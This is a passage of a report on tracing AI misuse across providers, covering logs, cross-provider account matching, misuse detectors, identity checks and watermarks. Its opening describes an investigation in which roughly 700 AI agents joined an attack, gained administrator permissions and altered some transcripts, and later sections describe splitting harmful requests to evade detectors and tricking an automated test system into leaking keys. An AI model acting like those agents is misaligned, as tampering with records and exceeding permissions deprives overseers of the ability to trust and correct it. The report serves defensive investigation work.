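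*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also explain why the agents joined, which they could not have learned from metadata.

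The transcripts nevertheless lacked one of the most basic fields in a minimum record, the time of each action. They gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. So some exact times existed, but apparently not in a form that OpenAI could readily export for the whole set.

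The record also had gaps. To measure them, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and some communication had taken place elsewhere. Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the stored messages, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held them. If a hash of the messages had been deposited with an outside party a week earlier, the investigators could have checked whether the messages had been changed.

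The investigation also depended on how OpenAI selected the data, because the investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and got the much broader set only on their third visit. Until then, they had mistaken an agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for a phase of a project. Ezell and colleagues recommend rerunning the model for severe incidents, but the investigators couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

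The investigators could not read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits to have AI agents do most of the analysis, but the agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The problem of volume was partly specific to this incident, since a person could read the 1,088 prompts from the Mexican breach in a few days.

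In other ways the investigators' task was easy, because one cooperative company held nearly all the records and everybody knew whose agents were involved. The investigation tested how well full logs can show what happened and in what order, but not whether anyone could connect accounts at different companies or identify a person behind them.

### Models sold through a cloud platform

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS may hold the log rather than the model's developer, but this arrangement changed during 2026. In June, AWS's documentation described a setting, required for certain models, that let AWS retain customers' data and share it with model developers. InfoQ (2026) reported that the rules for Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic access to Bedrock customers' inputs and outputs, including human review of flagged content. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this destroyed Bedrock's value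 as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers.

Later documentation calls that setting "legacy". AWS now does any required human review itself and does not share the content with developers. Police might therefore need to ask Anthropic as well as AWS about a June attack, but would ask only AWS about an attack under the later rules. They should check the terms that applied on the day of the attack. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of such pages.

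AWS's abuse-detection rules provide for storing customers' inputs and outputs with certain Bedrock models. But AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock doesn't store them, so an investigator could easily conclude that no record exists. The data can also be in an unexpected country, because if a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the retained data in the region that processed the request. AWS also plans to let some customers keep this data in their own storage under their own encryption keys, in which case investigators may need the customer's help to read it.

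The customer's log, if the customer turned it on, may also be stored in more than one place. According to the technical blog Barking Iguana, Bedrock sends any request or response body over 100 kilobytes to a separate storage location that the customer names. A batch of stolen business documents would easily exceed that size, so an investigator who copied only the main log could miss the most important prompt. The customer log also lacks the caller's network address, which normally appears in CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services.

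### Common formats in 2026

AI providers do not yet share a finished log format. OpenTelemetry's conventions come closest to a common list of fields, but Wang (2026) reported in October that they were still marked as in development and had not been officially released as of 21 August. The conventions leave out prompts, outputs and system instructions unless the person running the software chooses to record them. They also describe calls from the customer's side, so an attacker who wrote the application would control that log.

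ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard for AI system logging, covers timestamps, traceability, storage and access by third parties. It requires companies to explain how accurate their timestamps are, which would help investigators line up records timed by different clocks. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard was still at the final-draft stage in June 2026. The 2025 draft has organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so two providers could comply and still keep different records.

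The standard is meant to support the EU AI Act's logging rules, which apply to high-risk systems such as certain biometric tools. A general coding agent doesn't count as high-risk merely because a criminal could misuse it. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven laws, standards and guidance documents and found that all require automatic logging and some protection against tampering, but only those specific to AI require logging inputs and outputs.

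Several people have proposed more detailed formats through the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a portable archive of an agent's session with a hash-chained log and a signature. Hood (2026) proposes a log run by the platform, so that the party under audit can't forge its own trail. These proposals compete with one another and with the Agent Audit Trail, and the IETF has not adopted any of them as a standard.

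A shared format would save investigators from translating each company's records, but they would still need a way to link them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party pass a common identifier to the next, so that an auditor could later follow a task from one company's agent to another's. This could work well when one agent calls another directly. But in the invented case, the operator downloads the firm's files from one session and uploads them to another provider by hand, so the second provider receives no identifier.

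## How can records held by different providers be matched?

When providers' records share no common identifier, investigators have to link them using other signals. A signal is more useful when fewer unrelated people would produce the same match.

| Signal | Strong match | Weak match |
|---|---|---|
| Server address | A server rented by one customer, used at both providers on the same day | The address of a popular VPN, which many users share |
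| Payment instrument | The same card with the same billing details | A stolen card number that thieves sold to several buyers |
| Contact details | An email address that someone has used for years | A phone number rented to receive one text message |
| Victim names and files | Internal file names, or an exact copy of an unpublished document | The victim's public name |
| Reused instructions | A long instruction file that the operator wrote | A template from a public attack tool |
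| Timing | Work repeatedly stops on one account minutes before it resumes on the other | Both accounts are active at night |
| One provider's output as another's input | Several paragraphs of generated text, pasted in soon afterwards | A short or standard answer |

A server address is especially useful if the attacker reaches several models through the same machine. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a possible example in a campaign against a Mexican transport organisation. A server that the attackers used in April and June 2026 ran NextChat, an open-source web interface for models from different companies. If NextChat sent its requests from that server, each provider's logs would contain the same address. Unit 42 used security certificates for web domains beginning with "m-doxa" to connect this server to another that the attackers had used in February.

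A shared payment card can be harder to spot than a shared address. Providers often leave card handling to a payment processor and keep only a substitute number, which may differ between merchants. Investigators may therefore have to ask the processor whether one card paid for both accounts.

Log searches related to a victim need to be specific. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an intrusion at a water utility near Monterrey in which attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's models. Searching both companies' logs for the utility's name might also find its engineers, suppliers and customers. The security firm Dragos recovered 350 artefacts from the intrusion, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. Searching for the text of one of those scripts would return far fewer innocent people.

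Instructions can also identify an operation. Anthropic reported that some influence operations reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. But two unrelated hacking groups in the same report used publicly available attack frameworks, and one influence operator was preparing a course to teach others the workflow. Investigators should therefore remove any published text before comparing two instruction files, because unrelated operators may have copied it.

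Timing is weak evidence by itself, since a large provider has many users active at any minute. It becomes more useful when work moves from one account to another. Anthropic saw ShinyHunters affiliates steal a victim's API keys and then switch their attacks to those keys. If a stolen key were for a different provider's API, the work would stop in one company's logs and resume in the other's.

The strongest signal is one provider's output appearing as another's input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two users are very unlikely to receive several identical paragraphs. If the US provider logged a long answer at 02:17 and the European provider received the same text at 02:25, the text almost certainly passed from the first session to the second. The match also helps investigators order the sessions, and it doesn't require a watermark because they can compare the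 logged texts directly.

Anthropic has seen model outputs move between companies on a large scale. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, replayed its own models' conversations with users through Claude in more than 400,000 requests over 20 days. SenseTime, also Chinese, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Matching text in two providers' records therefore shows that the text moved from one provider to another, but the person who first received it may have sold it or passed it on.

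### How many false matches to expect

Suppose investigators have the operator's records from the US provider and want to find the same person among the European provider's 10 million active accounts. They first look for accounts that used the same server address. If this test wrongly matches 1 account in 100,000, it produces about 100 false matches. Even if the operator's account is on the list, any one match has only about a 1% chance of being right.

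They then check for the same unusual combination of software version and settings, which wrongly matches 1 account in 10,000. If the signals are independent, an innocent account that passes the first test is no more likely than any other to pass the second. The expected number of false matches is then

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.01.

The operator's own account might also fail a test, for example because the operator changed servers. Suppose it passes the first test with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, and therefore both with probability 0.4. In 1,000 such investigations, the search would find the right account about 400 times and a wrong one about 10 times, so a single remaining match would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the other searches would find nothing, but the operator could still have an account.

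This calculation assumes that the operator used the European provider. If only 100 of the 1,000 operators had, the search would find about 40 right accounts and still about 10 wrong ones, so only 80% of matches would be right. Investigators should therefore have some reason to suspect a particular provider before they search its accounts.

### When a shared relay produces both signals

The two false-match rates can't be multiplied if one cause produces both signals. Suppose the 100 false matches on server address are all accounts that use the same reseller relay. If the relay sends every request through its own software, all 100 may also have the same unusual settings. In that case, the second test removes none of them, and the chance that any one match is right stays below 1%.

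A shared VPN can cause a milder version of this problem. Its customers run their own software, but they may be more alike than a random sample of accounts, perhaps because the VPN is popular in one country. If 1 in 10 of the falsely matched accounts passed the second test, 10 false matches would remain, and a given match would have about a 4% chance of being right.

Such sharing is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The network mixed requests from companies copying Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic later found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Unit 42 found that the Mexican campaign and another against Brazilian financial companies used overlapping sets of relay servers, but it still tracks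 the two campaigns as separate clusters.

A single account can contain several people's work. One relay that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If one customer uploaded a stolen file and another wrote the suspicious instructions, the account would match on both signals even though no single customer did both. Investigators should therefore compare individual sessions rather than whole accounts where they can.

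They should also choose a second signal that the relay is unlikely to have created. A relay can replace its customers' addresses and payment details, but it normally has to pass their prompts on to the model. An internal file name in a prompt is therefore much better supporting evidence than another technical detail of the connection.

### Matching without pooling the raw data

Nearly all the accounts in such a search belong to innocent people, so two providers have good reason not to give each other complete customer lists, even where the law allows them to compare records. Several techniques let them look for matches while revealing less.

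The simplest method is a keyed hash. Two providers share a secret value, mix it into each item, such as a customer's email address, then hash the items in the same way and compare the results. Outsiders without the secret can't test guesses against the lists, but the providers themselves still can. To prevent this, they could have a third party compare the lists without giving it the secret, but this protection would fail if the third party shared the lists with either provider.

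Private set intersection lets two parties find which items appear on both their lists without exchanging the lists in readable form. One common version uses powers of numbers. The example below uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after each division by 23.

1. Both providers use the same public formula to turn file names into numbers. It turns the name of the firm's salary list into 4.
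2. The US provider chooses 3 as its secret number, and the European provider chooses 5.
3. The US provider calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to the European provider.
4. The European provider calculates 18⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3, and returns 3.
5. The European provider has a file with the same name. It calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the US provider.
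6. The US provider calculates 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3. The two results are equal, so it knows that the name is on both lists.

The method works because the order of the two secret powers doesn't matter: (4³)⁵ = (4⁵)³. If the formula turned a different name into 9, that name would end up as 6. Anyone could break this example by trying every secret number, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

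In this version, the US provider learns which of its own items are on the other list, and each provider learns how long the other's list is. A dishonest provider can still submit guesses, such as journalists' email addresses, to find out who uses its competitor. But the other provider must help check each entry, so it can limit how many are submitted. With keyed hashes, neither provider can limit the other's guesses once they have exchanged lists.

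Both methods find only exact matches, whereas similarity hashes are designed for near-copies. In SimHash, a widely used example, every word in a text has a small influence on every bit of its fingerprint, so changing a few words usually changes only a few bits. A computer then compares two texts by counting the bits that differ between their fingerprints.

SimHash works less well when someone rewrites a whole prompt. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a method developed at Microsoft that compares meaning instead. The method first removes personal details, then uses a language model to represent the text as a list of numbers called an embedding. It reduces each number to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. It then randomly flips some of the bits, about 12% in the main test, to make the original harder to recover.

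On paraphrased attack prompts, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash 0.77. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that the method finds. BinaryShield had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95 in a test with equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, which implies that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. But at that rate, comparing one prompt with 10 million others would produce around 800,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more paraphrases.

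In a harder test, the researchers mixed attack prompts with real chatbot conversations in a collection of 100,000. BinaryShield ranked the correct paraphrase first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. This would help an investigator who can read a handful of candidates, but a prompt will rank first even if the operator never used the second provider.

BinaryShield was built to find similar attacks across one company's services, not to tell whether they came from the same attacker. Prompts from two strangers who copied the same text from a forum would match very well. BinaryShield also removes the names of people and organisations, which are some of the best evidence that two sessions involve the same victim.

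Similarity fingerprints also reveal more than whether two texts match, because anyone who can compute them can write a guess and see how close it is. Gill and colleagues note that other researchers have reconstructed text from ordinary embeddings. They expect their bit reduction and random flips to make this much harder, but they did not test whether an attacker could still do it.

### Linking conversations within one provider

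Providers face a simpler version of the matching problem when one user spreads a harmful task over many conversations. Two studies tested detectors that analyze a user's whole history.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) created difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models usually refuse to answer. They split the questions into smaller, harmless-looking requests and simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Their detector scores every request for harmfulness, keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones, and gives these to a language model to judge together.

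The study reports the detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Considering users' histories rather than single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with one model, Llama-3-70B, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. The study shows how precision changes with recall but does not give a single false-alarm rate.

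*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), by two of BinaryShield's developers, tracks what a user has obtained rather than how suspicious the requests sound. Experts first list the components of each type of attack. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model then reads the answers in each session and marks which components they contain.

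Magnet combines these marks across all of a user's sessions. If one session produced the form and another the email template, the user's record would be 110, meaning they have the first two components but not the third. Repeated or irrelevant sessions don't change the record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a chosen share of the components for any attack.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, with these results:

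| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The scenarios were split evenly between harmful and harmless, so the figures imply that Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless cases. At that false-alarm rate of about 3.6%, a provider with 10 million innocent accounts would wrongly flag roughly 360,000 of them. The rate for ordinary users might be lower, because the harmless cases included failed attempts at attacks. Even so, Magnet seems better suited to choosing accounts for closer review than to deciding which ones to ban.

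Both studies' detectors make more mistakes when attackers try to obscure the pattern.

### What would change across companies

Both detectors assume that a provider can connect all of a user's conversations to one stable ID. An operator with accounts at two companies has no shared ID, so investigators would have to link the accounts before combining their histories. Isak and Dressman suggest linking them through payment instruments, device characteristics, login tokens or IP addresses, but leave this to future work.

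Once providers had linked the accounts, they could exchange Magnet's lists of components without exchanging the conversations. Suppose an attack needs five components, and the operator got two from the US provider and three from the European one. If each provider flags users who reach four, neither would flag the operator on its own, but their combined lists would contain all five. The providers would first need to agree on the components and mark them the same way.

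Wrongly matching records from two different people could do real harm. One person may have asked for a login page and another for code that sends marketing emails, both for ordinary reasons. If investigators mistook them for the same person, the combined record could look like preparation for phishing.

No published study appears to have tested this kind of matching across companies. Isak and Dressman ran attacks on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but kept each attack within one company's models. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) recommends a "cross-provider study" as a follow-up to another detection benchmark, which seems to mean repeating the test with other companies' models rather than following a user from one company to another.

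The best public evidence from practice is Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and other signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts used by DeepSeek, one of the three companies, also had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic does not say which records the companies compared or how many matches were wrong.

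To test these signals properly, researchers could ask volunteers to divide harmless tasks between accounts at two providers. They would then count how many of the known pairs each signal links, and how many unrelated accounts it links by mistake. Until someone publishes such results, false-match rates like the 1 in 100,000 used above are assumptions, and a court would have good reason to question them.

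## Can identity checks lead from an account to a person?

After matching two accounts, investigators still need to find out who used them. They can start with the information each provider collected when the customer signed up. In late 2026, that can range from an email address to a passport scan, a selfie and a background check.

### What providers ask for

A new user of Google's Gemini API gets an API key by default and can use some models without a billing account, according to Google's *Billing*. Paying customers have to give contact information and a payment method, and new ones usually prepay at least $10. Google rarely asks for a photo ID, and does so only after suspicious activity in a billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*.

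The French provider Mistral has let customers try its API without a card if they verify a phone number. DeepSeek lets users in mainland China register with a mobile number. Chinese carriers must record the identity of anyone who buys a SIM card, so the number can lead to an identity document that DeepSeek never saw.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for more identifying information before it gives access to certain products or models. A business may have to give its legal name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. An individual needs an original government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run dozens of verified accounts under one name.

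These checks also shut out some honest customers. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and its staff can't override a result. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes completing the ID and selfie steps, then being rejected with no way to retry. One post can't show how often this happens. Unlike an honest developer, a criminal who is rejected may have other identities to try.

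Anthropic asks some users for a physical ID and a live selfie. A spokesperson said this applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. The images stay with Persona, an identity-checking company. Anthropic can view them there and may have to disclose them in response to valid legal process, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

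Anthropic's privacy policy has also covered facial geometry templates since July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Software can use these measurements to recognise the same face elsewhere, and a person can't replace their face as they could a stolen card number. Theft is a real risk, since the chat service Discord disclosed in 2025 that intruders at a contractor may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users.

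The most thorough checks are for security professionals who want models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them. These organisations must confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

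An organisation can have at most 75 approved users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. If one of these accounts was used in an attack, investigators would start with a short list of people whose employer had already checked them. They would also be more likely to find a log, because Anthropic requires most members of the program to accept data retention.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, requires individuals to pass a government ID check and log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* vets organisations and requires them to track which employees use its models. Investigators might therefore have to ask the customer, as well as Google, who was using the model.

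Each check gives investigators a different next step:

| Check | Record it leaves | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Address, sign-up time, network address | Ask the email company who opened the mailbox |
| Phone | Number and time of the confirmation code | Ask the carrier who bought the SIM |
| Payment card | Billing name, payment dates, a full or substitute card number | Ask the payment processor or bank who holds the card |
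| Company verification | Legal name, registration number, name of the applicant | Ask the company who had access |
| Government ID and selfie | Images of the document and face, date and result of the check | Compare them with the issuing authority's records and with the suspect |
| Vetted access | Approved users, description of their work, security arrangements | Question a small group and examine their devices |

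Documented attackers have mostly not needed the accounts with the strictest checks, which is a weakness of this system. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September 2026 report covers. The attackers used its less restricted models, often through accounts that reveal little about their users. One Iranian operator developed spying tools with free accounts spread across 16 single-user organisations, so there would have been no card payments to trace.

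OpenAI does not expect vetting to stop all misuse either, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a complete account file can do little to identify an attacker who uses stolen API keys. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, worked on such keys for a month, tracking 42 targets, including European political parties and media, and getting inside at least 14. The hacktivist's software gathered keys that companies had exposed by mistake and rotated requests among those keys.

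Even if every account owner billed for the attacks had a verified company, a valid card and an employee's passport on file, those records would not have identified the operator. The network addresses behind the requests are a better lead, because they belong to machines the operator used. Anthropic published some of these addresses.

Another actor in the same report, GTG-50020, shows how stolen keys can create a convincing false match. This Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used the keys to attack the vendor and unrelated targets.

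If investigators compared those providers' records, they might find the same company name and billing details on each account. They would be right that the accounts had the same owner, but that owner was a victim of the theft. Shared payment details are much better evidence of who pays for two accounts than of who uses them. The vendor's own logs could help, because only requests made after the theft could be the attacker's.

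The attacker's infrastructure again revealed more than the account did. The attacker then used the same machines to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, so those companies' logs might share addresses unconnected to the original vendor.

A relay's account file is also a poor guide to its customers. According to Anthropic, more than a dozen customers shared the relay account mentioned earlier, for which someone had used a randomly generated email address and anonymising servers in the US. Even a real name on the account would probably have been the relay operator's, rather than that of the researcher who had Claude draft an entire grant application for virus research.

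Some customers don't know they are using a relay. In one ten-day period, the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, then presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. To identify one of these customers, investigators would have to trace a fraudulent Claude account to a proxy network, the network to Moonshot, and the request to an account in Moonshot's records.

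A relay that has never checked anyone's identity may still hold useful evidence. Anthropic found that some relays save their customers' conversations to sell to AI companies, so they might have the prompts and perhaps the addresses the prompts came from. Relays can also run on stolen keys, as Microsoft alleged of the network it calls Storm-2139. In that case, the account file identifies neither the relay nor its customers.

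A genuine identity document can lead investigators to the wrong person. GTG-50020 got automated registrations past identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces. The actor also took over sessions in which real people had just verified themselves, so the company would have had a victim's authentic document on file. A successful check shows only that someone presented an acceptable document on a particular day, and investigators still have to establish who used the account afterwards.

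People often reveal more while using an account than when registering it. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but the detail about the interviews probably didn't come from a sign-up form.

A suspect's other accounts may help too. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing a drone swarm, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. People have less reason to hide their names when doing legitimate work, so those eight accounts may be the best place to look for real names.

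### Making stolen keys less useful

Providers can limit the damage from stolen API keys by making them expire quickly or by tying access to a particular device or network.

Anthropic's Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. Customers' software will then have to use a method such as workload identity federation. With federation, a system the customer already trusts, such as its cloud platform, confirms the program's identity, and the program receives a temporary credential. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off.

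If keys expired after seven days, GTG-50029 would have needed at least five stolen keys in succession to operate for a month. An operator with software that constantly finds new keys might manage that, but each theft would give another customer a chance to notice and would leave another set of records.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. OpenAI says it also accepts requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses, so a thief who copied an API key to a rented server elsewhere could not use it to reach that model.

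These measures don't help much if the attacker controls the owner's computer. Anthropic describes criminals who distributed fake AI software that collected victims' logins and kept collecting new ones after the victims reset the old ones. If an attacker sent requests from the infected computer, the provider's log would contain the owner's credentials and usual IP address. A court might find that persuasive, so the defence should be able to have the computer examined for malware.

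Network restrictions also burden people who need to hide where they are. A journalist who connects through a VPN may use a different IP address every day. Requiring a fixed address makes sense for a powerful hacking model, but much less for an ordinary chatbot.

Providers could also cancel stolen keys sooner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Faster cancellation would have protected some of those targets, but deleting the key's history along with the key could destroy evidence. A provider should first save the recent requests and their source addresses, then tell the owner, who can say which requests were legitimate.

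### Making resellers identify their customers

Some AI providers already restrict resale by contract. Google DeepMind bars Fairwind partners from sharing or selling access. Anthropic lets an approved security firm use Claude on a client's behalf, but only if the firm's own staff operate it and the client never sees the raw output. It also accepts some defensive products that customers can't direct freely, but does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

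These rules would be too strict for ordinary software companies, many of which exist to give their customers access to a model. A lighter rule could require each reseller to keep its customers' details and label each customer's requests with a stable code unique to that customer. The provider could then tell customers' sessions apart without learning any names. Investigators would ask the reseller whose code it was.

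The US government proposed something similar for cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. The proposal also drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which addressed foreigners who rent computing power to train large models.

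The proposal would have required US cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department responsible for it. Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of cloud infrastructure was broad enough to include proxy services and domain name resolution, and warned that the requirements could be burdensome.

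Smaller companies had particular reason to worry, because a firm that rents out cheap servers has no compliance department like a bank's. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade body that wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized.

Comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which undercut the part of the proposal about training models. The older order on identifying customers did not depend on Biden's. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

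Such a rule could have helped in some known cases. In the OALABS case, Vultr would have had to verify the identity of any foreign customer who rented the machine that received the stolen Claude installation. Anthropic also describes a researcher abroad who reached Claude through a rented US server, using a private email service and an automatically generated username. The server's rental records might have contained a better lead than the Claude account.

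But the proposal applied to renting computing infrastructure, so it would not have made AI providers identify everyone who used a chatbot or coding agent. In the invented case, it would have covered the hosting company in country C only if that company was reselling a US company's servers. And if the attacker had hijacked a verified customer's server, the identity check would have led investigators to that customer, who was also a victim.

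### What banks and phone companies found

Banks and phone companies have had to identify customers for much longer, and their experience suggests that a legal duty does not guarantee a useful record. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify their clients, as banks must. Yet in 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. AI resellers are also numerous, competitive and spread across many countries, so a similar duty might produce similar results.

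Identity checks also help only if authorities use the information companies collect. Europol's *From suspicion to action* (2017) found that investigators in the EU followed up only about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports that banks and other businesses filed. This gives reason to doubt that identity checks would reveal many unknown attackers. It is weaker evidence against using them to reconstruct an attack, because investigators would be looking up an account they already suspected.

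The evidence on SIM cards is less encouraging. In *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016), the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduced crime. Operators pay for registration, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But the GSMA could point to Mexico, which introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after a review found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. Offenders can use a stolen phone or a card that somebody else registered, much as GTG-50029 used other people's API keys.

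Registration is better at identifying people who aren't trying to evade it, which is dangerous where the state persecutes them. The Malian surveillance platform mentioned earlier covered about 25 million SIM cards and could match people against the national biometric registry, according to Anthropic. The operator had the requirement for a court order removed from the part that compiled dossiers on phone numbers. A national register of AI users would give such an operator the names of people who had asked a chatbot about protests, abortion or how to contact a foreign journalist.

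Providers can reduce this danger by reserving document checks for the riskiest uses and by deleting the images once they have recorded the result. Investigators then couldn't compare the selfie with a suspect, but for an ordinary account that loss seems acceptable, because the people in the files are most likely innocent.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Even a verified customer may have handed the work to an agent, and a website it visits usually can't tell whose agent it is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending existing login standards to provide this information. One digital token would identify the user, a second would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user had authorised the agent to do. The website could check the tokens' signatures and log them.

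If the engineering firm in the invented case had such a record, it could go straight to the right provider with an identifier for the right agent. But the coding agent runs its commands on the operator's own machine, so the operator could leave the tokens out. The firm could refuse agents without tokens, but the operator could then log in with an employee's stolen password and pass for a person.

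Agent identifiers would help more when an attacker takes over an agent that a company uses legitimately. The log would then record the company, the employee who authorised the agent and the limits of that authority. Investigators could see which actions exceeded those limits and would know whose computer to examine first. To protect users' privacy, the issuer could give each website a different code for the same person and keep the records linking those codes private. Websites couldn't pool their logs to track someone across sites, but investigators with legal authority could still ask the issuer for a name.

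## Can an output be traced back to the model that produced it?

Sometimes investigators have no account to start from, only something the attacker left behind, such as a script on a server or a phishing email. They may then look for output provenance, which is evidence of which system produced an output, either in the output itself or in records kept about it. They may want to know whether an AI system made the file, which model it was, or which account requested it. These are separate questions. Investigators who prove that a model wrote an extortion message may still not know which company to contact, and once they find the company, they may still have to identify one account among millions.

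### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The best-known method comes from a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Language models write one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. After "please see the attached", for example, a model might be as ready to write "invoice" as "document". The method influences such choices, as *WaterJudge* (2024) explains in its summary of the scheme:

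1. Before the model chooses a token, software puts the previous token through a keyed hash function.
2. The result determines which tokens in the model's vocabulary are favoured. They make up a fixed share, g, but the list changes from one position to the next.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of each favoured token. The model then picks favoured tokens more often, but can still pick another if it fits much better.
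4. To check a text later, someone with the key recreates the list for each position and counts how many tokens were favoured.

In a text of T tokens without the watermark, about gT would be favoured by chance. The detector calculates how far the actual count is above that number, measured in standard deviations. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the same test in slightly different notation:

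z = (favoured count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and g is 0.5. An unmarked text of that length would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.07 = 4.2, and about one unmarked text in 70,000 would reach that count. If it counts 108, z is 1.1, and about one unmarked text in seven would reach that count.

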